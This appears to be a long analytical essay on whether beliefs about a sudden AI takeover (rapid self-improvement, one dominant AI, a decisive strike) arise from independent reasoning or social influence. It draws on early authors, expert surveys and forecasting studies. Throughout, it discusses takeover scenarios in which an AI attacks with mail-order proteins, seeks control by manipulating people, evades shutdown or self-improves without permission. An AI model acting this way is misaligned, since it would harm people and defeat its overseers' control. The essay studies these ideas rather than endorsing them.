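If people acquired the three beliefs socially, they should hold them separately, or not at all, before they encounter the texts and the community, and together afterwards. Comparing members with outsiders at one point in time can't test this, because selection in who joins and who stays would be enough to make the two groups differ. A test would need to survey the same people before they join and again a few years later, including those who leave.

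The details that people repeat could also show where their beliefs came from. Scholars work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes may independently write the same correct word but are unlikely to invent the same error. The example of an AI attacking with mail-order proteins could serve a similar purpose. An AI might attack in many ways, and a person who concluded on their own that it could strike decisively would have no special reason to choose that one. If most believers describe it, they probably got the example from Yudkowsky, directly or at second hand, though they could still have reached the conclusion independently.

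A stronger test would use beliefs that have no logical tie to takeover. In the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky also argued for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Nothing about foom follows from this interpretation, but if people took their beliefs from him as a package, those who expect a sudden takeover should accept it more often than others with the same knowledge of physics.

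Personality could produce the same pattern, because people who enjoy following an argument to a strange conclusion might accept both many worlds and the three beliefs about AI. Readers of *Superintelligence* who haven't read the *Sequences* would help to distinguish this explanation from the influence of texts. Bostrom doesn't argue for many worlds in that book, so if the beliefs come from texts, these readers should accept the beliefs about AI without being unusually keen on many worlds. If the beliefs come from personality, they should be unusually keen on many worlds too.

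The field's growth offers another way to test the two explanations. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and AI safety has become popular in ordinary computer science departments. Many of these newcomers became interested in AI by using chatbots and may never have read the founding texts. If the social explanation is right, they should link foom, a singleton and a strike much less closely than people who joined in 2010 do. If they link them just as closely after working through the arguments, but before spending much time with older members, that would favour shared reasoning.

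## Whether people outside the community reached the same beliefs

If one view of intelligence leads to foom, a singleton and a decisive strike, people outside the community who hold that view and think it through should reach the same three beliefs. If the beliefs have a social origin, people with no contact with the community may well worry about AI, but they will seldom worry about this particular sequence. Many people outside the community have already written down what they expect, so a first check doesn't require a new survey.

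### What counts as arriving separately

A person reached these beliefs independently if they came to hold all three without reading any of the founding texts or having contact with the people who wrote them. Many scientists think AI could do enormous harm, but some of them do not meet this definition because they expect slow progress, dozens of rival AIs and no attack.

Some people who meet even these conditions should still be excluded. In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, a military computer called Skynet learns at an accelerating rate, becomes self-aware after 25 days, and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. The film has a very fast rise in ability, one dominant system and a sudden strike, though the strike is not quite decisive because the survivors fight on. Someone who has never heard of Yudkowsky could have picked up most of these beliefs from the film.

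Yudkowsky's own test, that a real peer could have written his 2022 list of dangers unprompted, is stricter. The list, *AGI Ruin*, has 43 points, and in it he wrote that he had worked out the dangers "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody had prompted him. Nobody else had written such a list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years, and he concluded that humanity still had only one person who could. He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it up clearly. (MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version last updated in May 2025, leaves this passage out.)

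If he was right, hardly anyone had reached his whole position alone by 2022, which counts against the shared-reasoning explanation. But passing his test took more than holding the three beliefs. Much of the list is about why it is hard to make a powerful AI safe, and a person could expect a sudden takeover without being able to write a tenth of it. People who agree with a conclusion also seldom publish 43 points in its favour, so the lack of similar lists is weak evidence that others hadn't reached the same beliefs.

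By his own account, Yudkowsky also had a prompt for his belief in foom, though not for his belief in the danger. He came to the subject as a teenager through a book by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who was already predicting runaway progress, and later worked out that it would probably go badly.

### Turing, Good, Solomonoff and Vinge

Anyone who wrote before the founding texts existed can't have taken the beliefs from them. Four early authors are the usual candidates.

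In a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon leave people behind, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Turing's machines get better by learning and conversation, without redesigning themselves, so he described at most half of foom. He also imagined many machines, and didn't describe how they would take control. The worry in Butler's novel is nearly the opposite of a sudden strike, because people slowly come to depend on machines until the machines are the masters.

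I. J. Good worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, and they talked about thinking machines. In 1965 he added the step Turing had left out, a machine that designs its successor. He argued that this would lead to a rapid increase in machine intelligence, or "foom", but did not go on to predict a takeover. He grew more pessimistic with age, and in a 1998 autobiographical note he wrote that international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. There he attributed the danger to rivalry between countries rather than to a single AI that had surpassed everyone else.

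Ray Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed a series of milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. A later milestone was a machine about as good as a human at solving problems in several fields, followed within about ten years by ten thousand copies, which together would match the world's computer scientists. He then asked what would happen if these artificial scientists made computing cheaper, so that people could afford more of them.

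His model has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Spending adds scientists, and the more scientists there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double the power of a dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

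dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a definite date. That date is 4.6 years away if *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the human community. It is 11.1 years away if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years away if *R* is 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years was very likely.

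The end of this curve looks a lot like foom. With *R* at 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinite point and a hundred times about six weeks before. But the growth in Solomonoff's model comes from a whole industry buying more and cheaper machines, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario it comes from one program rewriting itself on hardware it already has.

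Solomonoff did not describe a singleton or a strike. He added, as an afterthought, that one large machine should be far more productive than several small ones with the same total power, because its parts can share everything they know. This could have led him towards a singleton, but he drew no conclusion from it about who would end up in charge. He expected people to go on making the decisions, using machines to predict the results. His main worry was that people would have no time to adjust, and he compared the change to getting relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers all in a single year.

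Vinge, who was also a mathematician, came closest. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that an intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences on a still shorter timescale. He thought this could sweep away all the old rules, perhaps in an instant. This is foom, and he named human extinction as one possible result. But he didn't argue that one AI would defeat everybody else in a single move. He wrote of "entities" in the plural, and AI was only one of the four routes he considered. Another was for people to become superhuman by connecting their minds closely to computers.

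| Author | Foom | Singleton | Decisive strike | Connection with later writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Partly | No | No | Worked with Good |
| Good, 1965 | Yes, with no timescale | No | No | Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all drew on him |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Partly, over about a decade | No | No | Yudkowsky often used his theory of inductive reasoning |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No | No, but extinction is possible | Yudkowsky read him as a teenager |

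All four therefore developed their ideas without drawing on the community, but none held its full set of beliefs. It is still hard to argue that foom is just a quirk of one online community, because capable people reached similar ideas decades earlier. It is less clear how many of them did so independently. Turing knew Good, Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky read Vinge, so Turing, Good and Vinge belong to a single chain of influence. Solomonoff cited neither Turing nor Good in 1985 and may have reached the idea independently, though he worked in a small field where such ideas were circulating.

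It is harder to interpret why Turing, Good and Solomonoff didn't say that foom would lead to a singleton and a strike. At least one of them might have said so if those outcomes were obvious, but none of them set out to ask who would win. Turing's talk was short, most of Good's paper was about how to build the machine, and Solomonoff was trying to work out dates. They do show that a person can hold the idea of an intelligence explosion for years without feeling pushed towards the other two beliefs.

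### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

More recent converts have thought about who would win, but by the time they became worried, the founding texts were hard to avoid.

Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its first edition, in 1995, already discussed what would happen if the field succeeded. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he dated his mature view to 2013 and 2014, when he came to think that the field had the wrong goal. Researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, and a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would lead to disaster, as King Midas's wish did when everything he touched turned to gold. But the textbook's 2009 edition had discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about friendly AI, and Russell endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out, so he fails the condition about reading. His argument also doesn't depend on the three beliefs,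 since a bad objective is dangerous whether the machine becomes powerful in a week or over thirty years.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI and Bengio turned to activism.

Hinton explained that he had stopped believing brains were better than digital neural networks. Thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which people can't do. He also no longer thought that AI beyond the human level was 30 to 50 years away. Bengio similarly said that ChatGPT was much better than he had expected, and that he began to fear for his children and grandson.

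Neither was new to the arguments. Hinton discussed superintelligence with Bostrom in 2015, when he expected it no sooner than 2070 and mainly feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. Bengio and Bostrom both spoke at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, and one of Bengio's doctoral students, David Krueger, was worried about existential risk long before 2023. Given this contact, neither man reached his conclusions in isolation, but that doesn't show that either deferred to anyone. Both had known of the danger for years without acting on it, and they say the progress of AI itself moved them to act.

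Bengio's and Hinton's estimates also suggest that they hold something weaker than the full set of beliefs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of doom of 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Hinton and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Bengio's 20% covers every kind of AI catastrophe, so he can't consistently give more than that to a decisive strike that ends human control, which means he doesn't think such a strike is likely.

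Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other experts disagreed. Deferring to them made him sound more optimistic than he was. Still, he usually describes AIs that seek control because it helps with almost any goal, and that get it by manipulating people. Several competing AIs could do that over many years, without a sudden takeover.

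All three men signed a paper in *Science* in May 2024. The University of Oxford, in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, described it as a consensus paper by 25 leading AI scientists on what governments should urgently do. The scientists warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. People can agree with that warning whether or not they expect foom.

### What 1,580 researchers said

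Surveys reach many more people outside the community. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that over half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

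The most useful evidence about foom comes from earlier rounds, in which the researchers judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. In AI Impacts' 2023 version, the argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of the 299 people asked, 9% thought this argument was quite likely to be broadly correct and another 20% thought it likely. The median answer in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was "about even chance".

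Researchers take the argument seriously, and a substantial minority think it is probably right. But it is much milder than foom. It concerns an acceleration of technological progress as a whole, and it allows five years instead of days or months. A thousand companies could produce that acceleration together, with no AI more than a few weeks ahead of the others. Even a respondent who was certain the argument was correct need not believe that a single AI would take control or attack suddenly.

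The respondents may also be unrepresentative of their field. When AI Impacts presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that only 15% of the people invited had answered, and suspected that worried researchers had been keener to do so. Another commenter calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a reported 40% who see a serious risk would really be just under 20%. The commenter thought such a large difference was implausible, because the invitation had mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates for known groups, such as academics and company researchers, differed by at most about one and a half times. A bias of that size would turn 40% into about 30%, which is still a large share.

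Respondents' lack of thought about the subject is a bigger problem than the low response rate. The same commenter pointed out that very few respondents had thought much about the long-term effects of AI, and some of the answers look like quick reactions. For example, in 2023 the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%, but it was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

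This leaves few good subjects for the test. The shared-reasoning explanation is about what people conclude when they think the question through, so testing it requires people who have done that independently of the community. Most surveyed researchers are reasonably independent but haven't thought the question through, as many people in the community have. Anyone who wants to think seriously about AI takeover today will almost certainly start by reading about it, and will soon come across Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work.

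### The same risk by different routes

People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about nearly everything that might cause it. Suppose Xavier and Yasmin each say in a survey that AI has a 10% chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity.

| Route | Xavier | Yasmin |
|---|---|---|
| One AI takes over suddenly | 9% | 0.5% |
| People gradually lose control to many AIs | 0.5% | 5% |
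| People use AI to make terrible weapons | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

The survey would record two identical answers. Yet Xavier thinks a sudden takeover is eighteen times as likely as Yasmin does.

Real estimates can also mislead about who expects a sudden takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, with a 46% chance of doom. That was his probability that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only 22%. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* quotes him as giving about 30% to a fast takeoff, and another points out that his bar for "fast" is low. Christiano calls a takeoff fast if the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four years. That would be extraordinary, but much less sudden than an AI becoming supreme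 in a week. The exchange began with a comment that many alignment researchers expect no project to get far ahead, and expect smaller disasters before any AI is able to destroy the world.

The physicist Michael Nielsen may be the closest example of a thoughtful outsider who worried early. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalled being quietly concerned about the subject as a teenager in the 1980s, long before Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote about it. He put the worry aside for decades, hoping somebody would solve the problem, and returned to it in 2023 with months of reading and conversation. He still thinks the danger is serious.

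But Nielsen reached a different set of beliefs. He observed that many people who worry about superintelligence imagine it taking over as a successor species. He was at least as concerned about people using it as a tool, because deep understanding of the world tends to enable destructive uses as well as good ones. There might be an easy recipe for ending humanity that we are too stupid to find, and a superintelligence could find it for anyone who asked. He also argued that if one company learns to make a safe superintelligence, others will use its ideas to make unsafe ones. This is close to the opposite of a singleton, because the danger comes from too many people having the power.

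Employees of AI companies come closer to predicting foom. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 of them warned of a real risk that automated AI research will accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. But they also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they wanted tools for slowing the whole frontier together. People who were sure that one project would leave the rest behind would have less reason to ask for such tools. Support for slowing down is even less specific to foom. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which a person could want for any of Yasmin's reasons.

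### Fears that came before the companies

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander defended AI company leaders against the charge that they talk about extinction to raise share prices, distract from present harms or obtain rules that shut out competitors. He replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His main example is Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who took part in a long conversation about AI risk in October 2013. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist then, and Amodei was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford.

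This is good evidence against the charge of a corporate plot, since Amodei had no AI product to promote in 2013. But it also shows that he was in contact with the community, because the conversation was with Yudkowsky, at a meeting about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) introduced Amodei and the two other guests as "members of the effective altruism community". The others were Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky saying that he had often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about what they saw as MIRI's bad strategy, so Amodei already knew the institute's work well enough to criticize it.

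It also shows disagreement. Yudkowsky's example of a catastrophe was an AI that was told to maximise smiling faces and filled the universe with pictures of smiles. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it fairly plausible that someone could build an AI that only answers questions, and that examining the inside of such a system shouldn't be too hard. Yudkowsky disagreed on both points. In the transcript, Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody fully understood parts of it.

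Amodei clearly didn't adopt all of Yudkowsky's views, but his recorded positions are mostly sceptical, which weakens Alexander's example in another way. The closest the summary comes to foom is an exchange about whether early AIs would do much to help build later ones. Steinhardt doubted it and Yudkowsky insisted that a very powerful AI would work on improving itself, but the summary includes no view from Amodei. According to Alexander, by 2017 Amodei was worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. This worry was about many competitors, so he could have held it without believing in a singleton.

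Some of Alexander's independent experts have similar connections. He cites Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, as evidence that people without a company's interests are worried too. But when Karnofsky asked in 2013 what Christiano was doing, MIRI's director said Christiano was developing mathematics that had come out of one of the institute's workshops. Alexander's argument required only that his experts be independent of companies, not of the community.

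Other company leaders fit the same pattern. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. Sam Altman did so in February 2015, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men held these fears before they helped to found OpenAI that December, but they had also already read Bostrom.

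## What changes believers' minds: arguments, leaders or events

Most of the prominent people who fear an AI catastrophe had encountered the founding texts by the time they said so, and we can't tell from their histories whether the texts gave them reasons or just a set of beliefs. How people later change their minds may be more revealing. If reasoning holds the three beliefs together, a good argument against one of their premises, or an event that counts against it, should weaken every belief that depends on that premise. If deference holds them together, people should change their minds mainly when those they defer to do.

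### Short readings and a public talk

Severin Field tested arguments directly in his survey of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and 87 of the 111 respondents went on to the last part of the survey after a short reading.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

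Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. The better they knew "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Just 21% knew the term well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.)

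Learning about instrumental convergence may persuade people that the risk is real. But people who are already worried may read more about AI safety and pick up the term, or belonging to the AI safety community may make people both worried and familiar with its vocabulary. The sample gives some reason to suspect that community membership contributes to the link. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also knew the term better than everyone else by one standard deviation, that difference between groups would produce a correlation of about −0.12 between knowing the term and agreeing that the risks are overstated. This is half of what Field found, and it would appear even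 if knowing the term made no difference within any group.

Random assignment can separate these possibilities, because if people change their answers after reading a text someone else chose, the reading itself caused the change. Field gave each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but no passage produced a significant shift.

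This is only weak evidence that arguments don't work. Each passage had about 22 readers. If individual changes varied by about one point on the scale, an experiment of this size would miss a true difference of half a point more often than it detected it. The reading also took less than five minutes. Some respondents reasoned about what they read and rejected it, since two of the four objections that Field prints are to the extrapolation of trends.

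A longer event had a clearer effect. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI rose from about 51% to 57%.

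| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts had as much room to raise theirs as the newcomers. On the shared-reasoning explanation, the experts largely kept their estimates because they had already taken the arguments into account. But newcomers also have the most reason to trust a speaker who knows more than they do. Soares is both a source of arguments and one of the best-known believers, so the survey can't separate the effect of his arguments from that of his authority. It also had no comparison group or later follow-up, and people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming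 title. Only two experts changed their estimates, too few to establish a trend.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

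The 22 participants formed two equal groups. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

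Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk.

The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI, and another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out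 after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave participants' views roughly unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

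The result fits both explanations. People who reason carefully from different starting points may never agree, and neither may people who trust different authorities.

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on this subject since, but the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly. A correction to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* clarifies that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. This is a prediction about colleagues' opinions. It is easy to mistake for the expert's own probability of rapid progress, which could be quite different. The panel could become useful evidence on deference if it asked experts for both.

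### What divided the two camps

In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned disagreed mostly about what would follow from capable AI. They gave similar odds that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

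Part of that gap is a disagreement about foom. Concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and soon lead to far more capable AI. Sceptics expected a long wait for AI that could do everything people do, including physical work, and more delay while businesses adopted it.

They also disagreed about whether an AI would try to kill everyone and whether it could succeed. Sceptics thought that only a small share of possible goals would lead an AI to wipe out humanity, and that some people would survive almost any attack. The likelihood of survivors explains only part of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other group.

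Nobody gave a probability for a singleton, but one concerned participant explained its role in the argument. When asked for the sceptics' best points, this person wrote that most stories of AI killing everyone need one AI to be much smarter than all the others, as well as smarter than people. If progress is smooth, many nearly equal AIs might have reasons to stop any one of them from breaking into military computers. Someone who can explain how the argument could fail has probably not just memorised it, although one person's answer is weak evidence about the rest of the group.

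Two general attitudes lay behind these disputes. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group had in mind the example of humans, whose arrival drove large mammals extinct on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments. Either attitude would affect all three beliefs, much as a theory of intelligence would. The Forecasting Research Institute also considered personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggested they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

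The camps agreed more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. People can therefore share a fear of AI without agreeing about a sudden takeover.

### When leaders change their minds

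Participants also answered questions about how their forecasts would change if certain things happened by 2030. For each group, the most informative question was about the opinions of people who already agreed with that group. For the group more worried about AI, it was whether at least three of five well-known safety researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. For the more skeptical group, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

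| What happens by 2030 | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.10% |
| They do not | 32% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster says at least 5% | 28% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster says less | 17% | 0.02% |

Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers, seven would not change their views at all if those researchers changed theirs. One of the seven said that these researchers think so differently that their current views are unpersuasive, and a change in those views would give little reason to reconsider.

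The size of this drop suggests that participants did more than defer to the researchers. Someone who only copied the researchers would go from 25% to about 12%. A fall to 6% makes more sense if participants imagined the news that would have changed the researchers' minds, such as a convincing way to make AI safe. Rosenberg and colleagues also thought participants were more likely to have seen their peers' opinions as a sign of new information than to have wanted to fit in. The answers show whom people would trust to interpret the evidence, but not what they would conclude if they saw it themselves.

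Direct evidence could have little effect. If evaluators found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade attempts to shut it down, the concerned group's median would be 25%, compared with 23% otherwise. Some participants would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would worry less because the tests had caught it. The median may therefore change little even when participants have reasoned a good deal about the evidence.

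Real shifts in belief after a leader changes their mind would be better evidence than imagined ones, but good cases are hard to find. The strong reaction to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post in April 2022 is little help, because nobody measured readers' estimates before and after it.

One dated case is from May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration lowered a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes were changing, and mentioned a statement by most of the leading figures. Copying the signatories' alarm would have given the participant no reason to become more optimistic, so the participant seems to have considered how people would respond to the statement. This is a single case, though, and the participant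 was already more worried than most.

Changes across a whole community are harder to interpret. Over five years, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time left until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five. Several leading figures shortened their forecasts during that period, but AI systems were also visibly improving. Machine-learning researchers, many of whom had little contact with the community, shortened their forecasts by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

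Comparing a leader's followers with other people would help isolate the leader's influence. If followers lower their estimate of foom by 12 points and other people lower theirs by 9 over the same month, following the leader probably accounts for at most about 3 points. Even those 3 points might reflect an argument that the leader published with the new estimate and that only followers read. The clearest evidence would come from a leader who announced a new number without giving a reason, when nothing else had happened. Public estimates might still understate the effect, because some forecasters deliberately publish figures close to their independent impressions to avoid starting a cascade.

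### Two facts that pull in different directions

As of late 2026, the best models from several companies are close in ability, and AI does a growing share of AI research. Someone who holds the three beliefs for separate reasons shouldn't become more confident in all three, or less confident in all three, because of these facts.

AI now does a growing share of AI research, so part of the feedback loop behind foom, in which AI helps to build better AI, already exists. But this doesn't show how strong the loop is. AI could do most of a laboratory's work without speeding it up much if people still had to wait for experiments or more chips.

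The close competition between companies is some evidence against a singleton. If no company is far ahead, each has less chance of leaving the rest behind, and its AI will face rivals that are nearly as capable. This evidence is limited too, because a lead of a few weeks could still be decisive in a fast enough takeoff, and companies may have private models well ahead of their public ones.

Neither fact is much evidence about whether an AI would want to make a decisive strike. Close competition makes such a strike somewhat harder, because other AIs might detect it or fight back.

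Suppose Zainab thinks foom is 50% likely. She thinks a singleton is 80% likely if foom happens and 20% likely if it doesn't, so 50% likely overall. After seeing AI do more research, she raises her probability of foom to 70%. After seeing how close the companies are to each other, she lowers her probability of a singleton given foom to 50%. Her overall probability of a singleton is now 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%, so it has fallen even though she is more confident of foom. Someone who accepted the beliefs only as a set would have no reason to separate them like this.

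The forecasts from 2023 suggest that both camps would respond to a clear sign of foom. Participants considered an AI that, without being asked, writes software that is better than it is at writing AI software, then uses that software without permission. If that happened by 2030, the median probability of catastrophe would rise from 21% to 30% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.21% among the sceptics. The odds would rise by a factor of about 1.6 for the concerned and 2.1 for the sceptics, so both groups would treat the event as evidence of similar strength. They would still disagree enormously because they started so far apart. Today's automated research is a much weaker sign, because people usually assign and supervise the work.

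Other impressive events were unlikely to change many minds. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems, but both groups had said that such a result would hardly affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

The sceptics have another reason to reconsider. In the 2022 tournament from which the organisers recruited them, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five. This weakens the general assumption that big changes take a long time, but it has less bearing on whether one AI will defeat all the others.

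### Who has revised what

None of the best-known believers or critics appears to have published probabilities for all three beliefs before and after these developments. Their public arguments allow only a rough comparison.

Yudkowsky has revised parts of the story separately. He partly conceded to Hanson about shared improvements, which affected the case for a singleton, and in 2021 he was uncertain about AIs below von Neumann's level, which affected the case for foom. Yet he remained convinced that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In his 2025 book with Soares, the AI's first attack no longer depends on a completed foom.

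This could be good reasoning. If several routes lead to the same disaster, an objection to one shouldn't greatly reduce the probability of the disaster. But Yudkowsky may also have started with the conclusion and be adjusting the route to keep it. To tell which, we would need to know what he would have accepted in advance as evidence against a takeover.

In March 2026, Soares was still arguing at Harvard that a sufficiently advanced AI would cause human extinction. A person could accept that argument without expecting AI to become that advanced within days, so his continued confidence in it is not evidence of whether he still believes in foom.

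The clearest revision at the AI Futures Project is about dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median forecast for very advanced AI of 2027 when the team began writing, 2028 when they published it, and about 2030 in 2026, though the definitions of advanced AI differed slightly. A later start doesn't mean a slower takeoff, so this revision doesn't change any of the three beliefs. *AI 2027* already had the singleton come from a deal instead of a large lead.

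Hanson's objection to a takeover by one small project stayed much the same from 2008 to 2014. Strong competition between companies is closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. But AI is doing a growing share of research, and this could still prove Hanson wrong if it eventually lets one company get far ahead of the others.

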